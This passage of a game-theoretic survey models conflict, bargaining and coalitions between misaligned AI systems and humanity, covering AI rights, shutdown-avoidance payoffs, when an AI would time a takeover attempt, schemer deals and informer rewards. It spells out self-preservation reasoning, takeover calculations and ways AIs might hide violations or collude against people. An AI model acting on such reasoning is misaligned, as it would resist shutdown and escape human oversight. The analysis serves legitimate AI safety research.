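An AI can copy itself, so it may not run short of time as Alice does, but it could run short of computer chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Suppose that it finds 100 primes with each hour of chip time, and that guiding a robot through a server repair would take five of those hours. The AI would then find 500 fewer primes. A human technician needs all day for the repair but will do it in exchange for a vaccine formula. The AI can work out the formula in one hour of chip time, in which it could have found 100 primes. Hiring the technician therefore leaves it with 400 more primes than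 guiding the robot would. If the AI becomes ten times better at finding primes, the difference rises to 4,000.

Now suppose electricity is scarce instead. The robot uses 10 kilowatt-hours for the repair, while feeding and housing the technician for the day takes 30. The AI would do better to make the repair itself, and it would have a reason to take the electricity that people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that comparative advantage protects people only if the AI's scarcest resource is one that people can do without. They suggest that a powerful AI might remove an energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power, making chips the limit again. But an AI short of chips would want to build more, and chip factories need energy and land.

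Comparative advantage also shows only that trading with people is better than having nothing to do with them, not that it is better than taking what they own. The AI would have to compare the 400 primes it saves on each repair with all the primes it could find using everyone's electricity, land and machines. In the model, if human labour became so unimportant that the AI gained 0.3 rather than 3 from each round, trade would need 16,667 rounds to be worth more than an attack, even without discounting. A victorious AI might also force the survivors to work for it, whereas the model assumes that an attack ends all exchange.

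The argument therefore makes it plausible that people could still sell their labour to much more capable AI systems, but it gives less reason to think that this trade would be valuable enough to prevent conflict.

### Whether rights would make AI systems too strong

An AI with property rights could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that these rights would matter only for moderately powerful systems, because a weaker system could do little harm even with money and a stronger one could win without it. Their model already predicts war with moderately powerful systems that have no rights, so granting rights can't make war more likely and at worst delays it.

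Salib and Goldstein admit that a delay could leave humans worse off. A moderate system might use its earnings to become a high-power one and attack when people no longer had any chance of winning. To do so, it would have to become so strong that it could win with almost no losses and would gain nothing from further trade. They think few systems would get that far, and illustrate why with an example in which war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

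If the AI gets stronger and its chance of winning rises to 90 percent, then by the same calculation it can expect 72 percent of all resources from war, and people can expect 8 percent. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful divisions to war, but all of these give the AI at least 72 percent. Trade might then prevent a war while people still lose most of what they have. The shift in power could also give people a reason to attack before the AI gets stronger.

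Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. They would also deny AIs the right to reproduce or to keep their activities private. Penalties could work at this stage because an AI with property has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would base each penalty on how much the offence helped the AI gain ungovernable power, since the offence might cause no immediate harm.

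People could also make war more harmful to AI systems. An off switch would be useful even if it worked only some of the time. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

These measures would help, but people would have to detect violations, and AI systems may be better at hiding them than people are at finding them. The claim that rights can't make war more likely also depends on the payoffs before AI systems have rights. Some systems without rights might not attack because they expect to lose, and money could change that expectation. Salib and Goldstein answer that a system which needed only some money to become dangerous was never low-power, since it could have persuaded people to help it or copied itself across the internet. That may be true of many systems,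 but it doesn't show that they would have attacked without the money.

### When the fear of shutdown leads to confrontation

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* leaves out trade and looks more closely at the AI's side of the decision. An AI earns a reward of 1 in each period that it runs. People shut it down with probability p per period, after which it earns nothing. It can accept this risk, or it can pay a cost C once to escape human control for good. With the same discounting by γ, the two options are worth

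accepting the risk: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

confronting people: γ/(1 − γ) − C.

The AI does better by confronting people if C is less than the difference between γ/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). This gives very different answers for different systems:

- A patient AI (γ = 0.99) that faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period would pay up to 48.75, or almost 49 periods' reward.
- A less patient AI (γ = 0.9) that faces a 10 percent risk would pay up to about 3.7.
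- An impatient AI (γ = 0.5) that faces a 50 percent risk wouldn't confront people even if it cost nothing.

An aligned AI would consider harm to people so bad that it would never confront them. For misaligned systems, the paper uses the theorems of Turner and colleagues to argue that almost all goals favour taking control at some point. Its own numerical examples support a narrower claim. If the penalty for confrontation is 50, even the patient AI in the first example would rather accept the risk of shutdown. In the model, avoiding shutdown leads to a takeover only because the AI has no other option.

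The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability q and failure leaves the AI with nothing, confrontation is worth 99q − C to the patient AI, where C is the AI's loss from the attempt itself, compared with 50.25 for accepting the risk. Confrontation would then need about a 51 percent chance of success to be worthwhile if C were zero, and 61 percent if C were 10. In the model, the AI must also choose between acting at once and never acting, which makes sense only if waiting can't improve its chances.

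Changing the risk of shutdown has an even larger effect. If people reduced it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period, the most reward the patient AI would give up to escape would fall from 48.75 to about 8. Below about 0.01 percent, it wouldn't confront people even if all it had to give up was the one period's reward lost during a takeover. Trade would also help. Suppose the AI gets an extra reward each period from dealing with people and would lose it by confronting them. At a 1 percent risk of shutdown, the extra reward would have to be at least 97 percent of its ordinary reward to deter a takeover that was certain to succeed and required no other sacrifice. At 0.1 percent, about 9 percent would be enough. Trade and protection from shutdown therefore work much better together than either does alone.

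The paper also adds a human player, who can trust the AI or shut it down first. It concludes that peace can't be an equilibrium unless confronting people would leave the AI worse off. But it calculates the AI's gain from confrontation as if people who trusted the AI still shut it down at the same rate p. If trusting the AI meant never shutting it down, p would be 0 and confrontation would always leave the AI worse off by C + 1, so peace would be an equilibrium even with a misaligned AI.

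This difference comes from the AI's motive. In the confrontation model, the AI fights only because it fears shutdown, so a promise it could rely on would be enough to prevent a fight. In Salib and Goldstein's game, it would also attack people who would never harm it, because it wants their resources. A promise doesn't remove that motive, though trade might. People would also find it hard to make a reliable promise, since they could change their minds later. Game theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side can't bind itself to keep it. People would find it similarly hard to trust the AI because, as the paper points out, working out what a complex agent would gain from a takeover may take an impractical amount of computation.

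### One player or several

Both models treat the AI side as a single player. Salib and Goldstein note that theorists of war often treat countries this way. They argue that the assumption may be literally true of AI, since the first sufficiently capable system could make millions of coordinated copies of itself with identical goals. Its arrival might also discourage companies from investing in rival systems.

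Copies of an AI system would share a goal only if they all wanted the same state of the world. If each copy wanted to finish its own task or keep itself running, their interests would conflict despite their identical instructions, like those of two people who both want the last seat on a train. The copies would also need a way to agree on a plan and rely on each other to carry it out. Investment in rival systems might also continue, since several companies are racing to build them and none has an obvious reason to stop if another wins.

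With several AI players, some might attack while others trade, so "AIs attack" is no longer a single move. People could offer an individual AI a better deal for staying out of a war or reporting plans for one. A single hostile system might also start a war that the others didn't want. The confrontation paper conjectures that peace requires that every advanced AI would be worse off if it seized power, but doesn't prove this.

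## Acting early or waiting during a takeoff

The models of conflict and trade above either hold each side's strength fixed or give an AI a single choice between acting at once and never acting. Neither assumption holds during a takeoff. An AI that would almost certainly lose to people this year might win next year, or a newer system might have replaced it by then. People, in turn, may be unable to stop later what they can still stop today. Each side therefore has to decide when to act as well as whether to.

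### Why a later shift in power can cause a conflict now

Because war is costly, both sides would normally prefer some division of what is in dispute to fighting over it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, and one of his main examples of it is a shift in power.

Suppose people and the AI side have one unit to divide in each of two periods. If they go to war, each side loses 0.1 units, and the winner takes everything from that period on. People would win with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. Fighting in the first period would therefore give people an expected 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 units.

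If people keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period the AI is stronger and sets the terms, as the rising side does in Fearon's model. It will offer just enough to keep people from fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to people, and they do better by attacking.

Both sides would do better under a binding deal than in a war now. If people received 0.9 in each period, they would have 1.8 rather than the 1.7 they can expect from war, and the AI would have 0.2 rather than 0.1. But in the second period the AI could take 0.9 instead of the promised 0.1, and people know this in advance. If q is people's later chance of winning, peace is worth 1 + q − 0.1 to them. This reaches 1.7 only when q is at least 0.8, so bargaining can prevent a war only if their chance of winning falls from 0.9 to no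 lower than 0.8.

People are the declining side, and as Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept. They don't expect the AI to attack them later, and neither side has misjudged the other. The problem hurts the AI too, so it might gain by limiting its own growth. If it could hold people's later chance at 0.8, it would end up with 0.3, three times what it can expect from a war now. People would have to be able to check the limit, and the AI would have to be unable to undo it.

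Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, allows the stronger side to be more generous. The AI could credibly promise people everything beyond what it could get by fighting later. A later war would be worth 0.7 to the AI, its 0.8 chance of winning minus the 0.1 it would lose in the fighting, which leaves 0.3 for people. Peace is then worth 1.3 to people, and bargaining can succeed if their later chance of winning is only 0.6, but it still fails because that chance is 0.2. In general, Powell finds that bargaining fails when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than a war would waste. Here that amount grows by 0.6, from 0.1 now to 0.7 later, while a war would waste only 0.2.

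A slower takeoff also makes bargaining easier. Suppose there are three periods, with the same rules and Powell's generous promises. If people's chance of winning drops from 0.9 to 0.2 after the first period and stays there, war must do at least 0.65 of damage to each side before peace becomes possible. If the chance instead falls to 0.55 in the second period and 0.2 in the third, damage of 0.3 is enough. With damage of 0.1, bargaining would still fail in both cases.

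The theory has some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the war. He thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

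Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The two-period case solves it by assuming that the winner keeps everything. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because people who shut down a dangerous system still know how to build one. If people win but someone trains an equally strong system before the second period, they would get 1 in the first period and 0.1 in the second. War would then be worth only 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 = 0.89, less than the 1.1 they would get from peace. A preventive attack therefore makes sense for people only if they can also stop the next system from being built.

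### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He expects commitment problems to be unusually severe for them because AI models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI. He considers the sudden gains especially dangerous, which fits the three-period case. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* extends this worry to states racing each other to superintelligence.

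People and AI systems might bargain over some things that themselves shift power. An AI becomes weaker if it accepts an off switch and stronger if people let it improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it grants a limited shift in power. But bargaining may be able to handle a limited shift. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which states divide territory that affects their military strength. They never fight as long as each small concession changes their chances of winning only slightly. If those chances can jump, and a war would destroy a fraction d of everything, Powell finds that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain between patient states. For a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

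People might therefore be able to trade self-improvement in small steps, if they could measure each step before agreeing to the next. An off switch is harder to divide, although it could cover only some copies of a system. Sudden new abilities would undermine either arrangement, because a step that looked small might turn out to be large.

Disagreement about who would win a war can also prevent a deal. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, each side wants a share of at least 0.8 times its estimated chance of winning. No division can satisfy both if their estimates add up to more than 125 percent. If people think they have a 90 percent chance and the AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance, they will fail to agree even though neither wants a war. Goldstein lists several reasons to expect such disagreement: scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, the two sides have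 never fought before, and many people may assume that AI will always be docile.

The side that underestimates its chance of losing can't rely on asking for proof, because the other side may lose its advantage by providing it. According to Fearon, Japan's leaders knew before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 that their forces were better than the Russians believed, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI that relied on a weakness in people's defences would be in the same position, since people could repair the weakness once they knew of it.

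Goldstein's other commitment problem concerns how far a war would go. Each side can fight a limited war or a total one. Each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. This is a stag hunt, in which a side does better by fighting a limited war only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will do the same.

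Human enemies have often limited their wars with the help of focal points, which are options that each side picks without communicating because it expects the other to find them obvious. Goldstein uses examples from the economist Thomas Schelling, such as shorelines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many such limits work because they protect both sides. An army that spares the enemy's cities hopes that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster.

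Fearon doubts that a pure stag hunt would cause much trouble between two states, because they could talk. People and AI systems could talk too. But in Goldstein's game, even a side that plans a total war wants its opponent to hold back, because it then gets 0.3 rather than 0.1. A promise of restraint is therefore weak evidence by itself. Without limits that both sides trust, neither can start with a small attack and count on stopping there, so a side that decides to act must risk everything at once.

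### How long an AI would wait

An AI with goals of its own has the opposite problem from people, because its chances may improve if it does nothing. Suppose it would succeed in taking control with probability 0.2 if it tried now and 0.5 if it tried later, and that success is worth 1 and failure 0. If s is the probability that the AI survives until the later date without being replaced, waiting is worth 0.5s and trying now is worth 0.2, so waiting is better only if s is greater than 0.4.

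An AI would do better to wait if its chance of surviving until later is greater than its present chance of success divided by its later one. If it expected its chance of success to rise tenfold, it would wait even with only an 11 percent chance of lasting that long. If it expected a rise only from 20 to 22 percent, it would need to be more than 91 percent sure of survival. An AI would therefore hurry when its chances are improving slowly and it is likely to be replaced. A low chance of success wouldn't by itself make it wait.

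Now add a third option, a tolerable peaceful life worth v, which people guarantee even if they later replace the AI with a newer system. If accepting it rules out a takeover, the AI accepts when v is greater than both 0.2 and 0.5s:

| Chance of surviving unreplaced | Acting now | Waiting, then acting | Peace must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
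| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Protecting the AI from replacement can increase the concessions needed to keep the peace, because it gives the AI time to become more dangerous. Protection had the opposite effect in the confrontation model because the AI there couldn't improve its chances by waiting.

The table also assumes that the AI can commit to not attacking later. If it can enjoy peace and still attack later, peace must be worth more than 0.5 to prevent the attack, whatever the risk of replacement. A smaller guarantee would still delay an attack. If a replaced AI received something worth 0.2, it would never gain by acting early, since waiting would give it either that 0.2 or a 0.5 chance of success. People could use the delay to improve their defences, but they would still have to deal with the AI later.

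*Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs that should settle for little in return for peace. A schemer is a misaligned AI that acts strategically and undermines efforts to make AI safe. Early schemers have at most a 1 percent chance of ending up with significant control of the future, even with their successors' help, and can expect more capable systems to make them obsolete. Redwood Research proposes that people pay such an AI to reveal its misalignment and help make later systems safe. The money would go to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests.

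If an AI's takeover attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the AI does better to accept any payment worth more than 1 percent of what a successful takeover would be worth to it. But it must believe that people will pay. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will keep their word, the promised payment has to be worth more than 10 percent of a successful takeover. Redwood Research considers human credibility the main obstacle to such deals, but is tentatively optimistic that people can overcome it.

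Time may be the harder constraint. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a fast takeoff might leave only a short window for deals. Before that window, people can get what they need from a system without offering anything in return, and afterwards the system may be so capable that nobody has enough to offer it. A company also lacks the authority to promise an AI a share of the distant future, and a government may disapprove of private negotiations with a system known to be misaligned. Institutions for making such deals would probably have to exist before the window opens.

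### Replacement by newer systems

Rivals give an AI another reason to hurry. Suppose that its chance of defeating people is multiplied by a each year, while the number of competing AI systems is multiplied by b. If people lose, the systems fight among themselves, and each is equally likely to win. The AI's overall chance of winning is then multiplied by a/b each year. With a = 3 and b = 2, it rises by half, so the AI does better to wait until its chance of defeating people stops growing so fast. With a = 1.2 and b = 1.5, it falls by a fifth, so the best time to act is now, whether the present chance of success is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

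A new version of the same AI can be a rival too, if its developers have changed its goals. The conclusion is that weak systems that improve slowly would act first, and that most of them would fail. People would see a series of failed attempts long before they faced a system that could win, and each failure would be a warning and a chance to tighten security.

The argument for acting early depends on replacement being as bad for the AI as a failed attempt. In Redwood Research's fictional scenario, by contrast, a misaligned model carries out small acts of sabotage but never attempts a takeover, because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. Its more capable successor eventually takes over. Waiting makes sense if getting caught would be worse for the AI than being replaced. If an attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and failure would eliminate even a 2 percent chance that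 a successor will achieve the AI's goals, the AI has a reason to wait, and people might then get no warning.

An AI needs a lower chance of survival to justify waiting if its successor might share its goals. If s is the probability that the AI survives unreplaced, g is the probability that a successor shares its goals, and either would succeed with probability 0.5, then waiting is worth 0.5[s + (1 − s)g]. An AI with only a 20 percent chance of surviving unreplaced would still wait if g were above 25 percent.

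It's unclear whether g would be that high. Redwood Research notes that shared goals don't help an AI that cares about itself in particular, and that developers could change the training data so that goals differ between generations. A successor with different goals might reward the AI for its help, but the two couldn't agree on this in advance. The AI might try to give the successor its own goals, but its developers would already have failed at a similar task with far more freedom to experiment. The replacement argument is therefore most convincing for systems that care about their own survival or expect their successors to have different goals.

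### Whether the leader attacks its rivals

An AI that is ahead of the others could try to remove them before they catch up. In the model of head starts, the leader succeeds if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag and defence time combined. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then ask whether the leader would want to attack. The leader compares the value of leaving its rivals alone with the expected value of attacking. Suppose success is worth 1, leaving the rivals alone 0.6 and failure 0.5. The leader attacks if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If retaliation makes failure worth nothing, that chance must be above 60 percent.

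They expect attackers to have an advantage at first. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both have found the same flaw. Once the defender has the resources to find nearly all the flaws in its software, it may gain the advantage.

Additional rivals make an attack less attractive, since the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has a 92 percent chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 66 percent chance of defeating all of them when there are five and a 43 percent chance when there are ten. Dividing its resources among so many targets would lower these figures. Rivals with the same weaknesses would be easier to defeat together, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that variety among AI systems favours a multipolar outcome.

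An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because someone else could strike while it is still preparing its own attack.

This seems to contradict the replacement argument, in which more rivals make an AI act sooner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, however, assume that an AI can defend itself and that a successful defence also protects it from later attacks, so rivals give it no reason to hurry. But defences against other AI systems may be useless against its own developers, who can replace it without a fight. Competition could therefore keep AI systems from attacking each other while the threat of replacement still pushed some of them to act early against people.

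Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model because they expect the commitment problem to make it fail. A weaker AI that made concessions couldn't be sure the leader wouldn't attack afterwards. Fearon's work suggests that if fighting would make each side lose the equivalent of 0.1 of what they are dividing, no peaceful division is stable once striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 0.2. With a smaller advantage or greater losses from fighting, a peaceful division could still be stable.

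Rivals might also wait together. Suppose there are two systems like the earlier AI, which has a 0.2 chance now and a 0.5 chance later. If one acts early, the other gets nothing, because it faces either a victorious rival or people who have tightened security. If both wait and later share the 0.5 chance equally, waiting is worth 0.25 to each, which is more than 0.2. So neither has to act early out of fear of the other, as long as each is more than 80 percent sure that the other will wait.

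If three systems share the later chance equally, each gets only 0.17 and would do better by acting now. Waiting would be better only if working together raised their joint chance above 0.6.

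## When AI systems gain by siding with each other

Several AI systems may have a better chance together than alone, but they have to divide whatever they win. If some of them could do better by forming a smaller group or siding with people, the group may break up before it acts. Game theorists study this problem with coalitional games, which specify what each possible group can achieve but leave out the moves its members make.

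### Coalitions that hold and coalitions that don't

A coalitional game has a set of players N and a function v, where v(S) is the total that the members of a coalition S can secure without outside help. The theory assumes that members can bind themselves to a division of the gains. AI systems might do this by inspecting each other's code, but for now it is an assumption that they can.

A game is superadditive, meaning that it has synergy, if separate coalitions never lose by merging:

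v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T), whenever S and T have no member in common.

Synergy is a reason to form the largest possible coalition, but the members may still be unable to agree on shares. Let xᵢ be player i's share of v(N). A division is in the core if, for every coalition S,

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S), adding up the shares of the members of S.

No group can then do better by walking out.

Suppose three misaligned AI systems want a prize worth 100, which is control of everything people now control. In the first case, a system has a 5 percent chance of success alone, any two have a 25 percent chance, and all three have a 60 percent chance. In the second case, any two already have a 60 percent chance, a third adds nothing, and one alone has no chance. The expected gains are:

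| Who acts | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 5 | 0 |
| Any two | 25 | 60 |
| All three | 60 | 60 |

Both games are superadditive. In the first, an equal split gives each system 20. A system that left alone would get 5, and two that left together would get 25 in total instead of 40, so the split is stable. Unequal splits can be stable too. Any two systems must get at least 25 between them, so the third can get up to 35, and every division that gives each system between 5 and 35 is in the core.

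In the second case, two systems can leave an equal three-way split and take 30 each. The excluded system can then offer one of them 35 and keep 25 for itself. The system that just lost its partner can outbid that offer, and the bidding continues. No division ends it, because every pair would need at least 60 to stay in the split. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 180. That sum counts each system twice, so the total would have to be at least 90, but only 60 is available, so the core is empty. For three identical systems, a stable division exists only if all three together can get at least one and a half times what a pair can get.

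Complementary abilities hold a coalition together because each member needs the others. For example, one system might run the data centres, another might have the trust of officials, and a third might operate factories. Systems that can all do the same things don't need each other in this way, and they can always undercut each other.

An empty core doesn't make people safe, because two interchangeable systems might act before the third can tempt either of them away, and they would succeed as often as all three. Losing a member doesn't lower their chance of success as long as a replacement is available. The complementary coalition has less trouble agreeing on shares, but losing one member cuts its chance of success from 60 to 25 percent.

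Little is known about how well this theory describes language models. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of games between models often used only two or three agents, too few to study how larger coalitions form. In the paper's own 2,400 episodes, a special prompting method made coalitions significantly more stable. Coalition stability may therefore depend on the models' prompts as well as on the payoffs.

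### What people would have to offer

People can bid too. In the first case, a system with an equal share expects 20 from the coalition, so a credible offer worth more than 20 gives it a reason to leave. If people make the offer to one system, the other two can respond by raising that system's share to as much as 35. This doesn't work against an offer open to whichever system accepts first, because no matter how the three divide 60, at least one of them gets 20 or less and would do better with an offer of 21.

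The two remaining systems would still have a 25 percent chance of success, so people would also want evidence that let them stop the others. Such evidence matters even more in the second case, where removing one system changes nothing. Paying all three to stay out would take 30 each, or 90 in total, nearly the whole prize. But if one report were enough to stop the plan, people could look for the system that the other two had excluded. That system expects nothing from the other two and would inform on them for very little, provided it knew about the plan.

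All these offers have to be credible. Let q be the probability that people keep their word, and r the probability that the other AI systems keep theirs after they win. If a broken promise is worth nothing, a system with a promised 20 will leave when

offer > 20 × r/q.

If the system trusts its partners completely and gives people an even chance of honoring their offer (q = 0.5), the offer must exceed 40. At q = 0.2, it would have to exceed the whole prize. But if the system also gives its partners only an even chance of keeping their word, an offer just above 20 is enough again at q = 0.5. The offer needed depends on whether the system trusts people more or less than it trusts the other AI systems, and writers on AI takeover disagree sharply about that.

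### Ruthenis's case for an alliance of AI systems

Some proposals for controlling AI would play misaligned systems off against each other. Since systems with goals unlike ours probably have goals unlike each other's, the hope is that they will betray one another and help people. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that this would fail. (AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.)

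Ruthenis argues that two systems with unrelated goals would have reason to side with each other even without loyalty, because both would prefer an even chance of winning to certain shutdown. Only systems with almost exactly opposite goals would lack this common interest. Ruthenis thinks that superintelligent systems could probably also predict each other's decisions, inspect each other's code and exchange messages that people wouldn't notice, but considers these abilities unnecessary for the argument.

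The main claim is that powerful parties negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than they do with weak ones. Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe whose land is wanted by two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet many times before the tribe's next meeting with the nation it approached. That nation hints at the offer to win some other argument, and its rival grows suspicious, which makes the plan less likely to work. Eventually the rival makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the land. This can happen even if neither nation dislikes the tribe, because the tribe isn't present when they bargain.

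If people need a week to agree on an offer and AI systems can answer it within a second, the other systems have time to beat any offer made to a particular one. In the first case, two systems do this by raising the third's share to keep it. Speed helps them less against an offer that is open to any of them, because raising one system's share lowers another's. When the core is empty, no division is stable, and faster bargaining only lets interchangeable systems outbid each other more often. Greater precision might help them more if it let them make agreements they couldn't break.

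A reader replied to Ruthenis that colonisation didn't go this way. Colonial powers fought each other for territory and rarely cooperated, and local peoples took sides. The reader said the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot, and thought their choice of allies had mattered. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off by playing both sides. The history is evidence against the idea that strong parties naturally unite, but it also suggests that the weak can lose badly even when the strong fight each other.

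The same reader argued that some AI systems would be partly aligned with people, and that these would form a coalition around human interests. The fully misaligned systems might then form a rival coalition out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The comparison is loose, since the Soviet Union joined the Allies because Germany had attacked it and not because it shared their values. But the argument doesn't need the comparison. Mohseni's measure of alignment, α, is the weight that an AI gives to the human payoff as against its own goals. Suppose people have 100 if they keep control and nothing if they lose it. For one of the three complementary systems, the options are worth

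joining the coalition: 20(1 − α) + 40α

reporting it, if that stops the plan: 100α.

Even without a reward, reporting is better when α is above 25 percent. If people pay 10 for the report, α only has to be above about 17 percent. Partial alignment and payment therefore reinforce each other, and neither has to be large.

A coalition that needs secrecy would also have to avoid inviting any system that would report it. If each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned enough to report, a group of 20 has an 88 percent chance of containing at least one that would. Misaligned systems that could recognise each other would leave the aligned ones out. If they couldn't, every invitation would risk exposing the coalition.

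### Whether an AI would trust people or its partners

In July 2025, the two sides of this dispute discussed *AI 2027*, the takeoff scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, misaligned American and Chinese AI systems cooperate and take over the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that people could defend themselves better than they do in the scenario. Kokotajlo (2025) republished the reply with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other readers joined the discussion.

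Lukas Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils if no aligned one existed. GideonF suggested that people could offer one AI 80 percent of all future resources to defeat two others with human help, much more than the third it would get from an equal split with them. Ruthenis answered that people could neither enforce such a deal nor check that the AI meant to keep it. In Ruthenis's view, the AI would have no more use for people once it had won, and if they asked it for tools to verify its intentions, it would give them tools that didn't work.

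This objection is strong against a deal that makes one AI dominant, but weaker against a deal with an AI informer, which hands over evidence first and is rewarded later. People still have to check the evidence, but they don't have to rely on the AI's promises about the future. The AI does have to rely on their promise to reward it.

Tom Davidson argued that people have the advantage here because they can make offers openly and use legal institutions that they have an interest in preserving. AI systems planning a takeover would have to break the law and lie, which would make their promises to each other less believable. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another once they have destroyed the rule of law. A single group of AI systems could also expose all the others by telling people about the plan.

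Finnveden replied that the systems would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. Even if they failed, the danger of betrayal might deter them less than Davidson suggests. Suppose that after a victory any two of the three systems can take everything from the third. Each then has a two-in-three chance of getting 50 and otherwise gets nothing, which still averages 33. The prospect of betrayal makes joining less attractive mainly when a system is weaker than its partners, dislikes risk, or expects a destructive fight. If a fight would destroy 30 percent of the prize, the expected gain from joining the first coalition falls from 20 to 14. The weakest member will often be the easiest to win over.

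How much people would have to offer an AI also depends on how much it wants. Davidson pointed out that a small offer could be enough if extra resources soon lost their value to the AI. An AI that has no use for more than 1 percent of the prize has a 60 percent chance of getting all it wants in the first coalition, so a guaranteed 0.6 percent would be just as good. An AI whose gains keep rising in proportion to its resources would want more than 20 percent. Finnveden was thinking of this second kind of system, and he thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would offer such systems a large share of the future, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that very capable AI systems would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, but that people might not.

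They also disagreed about whether people could judge the evidence when AI systems accused each other of being misaligned. Finnveden thought that people would be unable to do so once the systems reached some level of capability. Davidson answered that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as proof that a system had tried to copy itself out of its developer's control. Misaligned systems might avoid any plan that an informer could explain simply, but this would leave them with fewer plans. Davidson's case seems stronger for systems that are roughly as capable as people. It weakens as systems become more capable than people, because a superintelligent system could fake evidence as easily as it could provide real evidence, and people would have little reason to believe any report.

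### Coalitions that include some people

Davidson first asked in the exchange why misaligned systems would collude with each other "rather than with some human group". A company or part of a government, for example, could legally own computing power and give orders that others obey. AI systems can't easily do either, so such a group's abilities complement theirs.

Suppose a faction of people and either of two interchangeable AI systems can together expect to gain 60, but neither the faction nor the systems can gain anything without the other. The only stable division gives the faction all 60. If one system asked for 10, the faction could hire the other for 5, and the first could then offer to work for even less. But if the two systems refused to undercut each other and bargained as one, the faction couldn't replace them. An even split between the faction and the pair would then give the faction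 30 and each system 15. So AI systems can gain by siding with each other even against people they have no wish to overthrow, much as two petrol stations gain by both keeping their prices up.

Competition between factions can also benefit an AI system. If two factions need the same system and it needs only one of them, the system can collect the whole gain. A single faction dealing with two systems keeps its advantage only as long as they need it. If the two systems become able to gain 60 without any people, the faction is then one of three interchangeable players, as in the second case above. If it later has nothing to contribute, its stable share is zero.

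Davidson noted that offering an AI a deal requires the agreement of only a few people. Finnveden doubted that a few people could offer much of lasting value. Without a government's support, they would struggle to give an AI legal rights that others were unlikely to reverse, or weapons to defend its position. A small faction may therefore be better able to trade for information than to form a lasting alliance.

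People outside the faction have little reason to prefer such an alliance to a takeover by AI systems alone. Kokotajlo imagines power concentrating around one American and one Chinese company and their AI systems. If those two groups made a deal, the rest of the world would have no part in it.

### Rewards for the first informer

Competition authorities have long used leniency programmes to turn cartel members against each other. The first company to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment, while the others are fined. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe the result as a race to confess in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco cooperated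 later and had their fines reduced.

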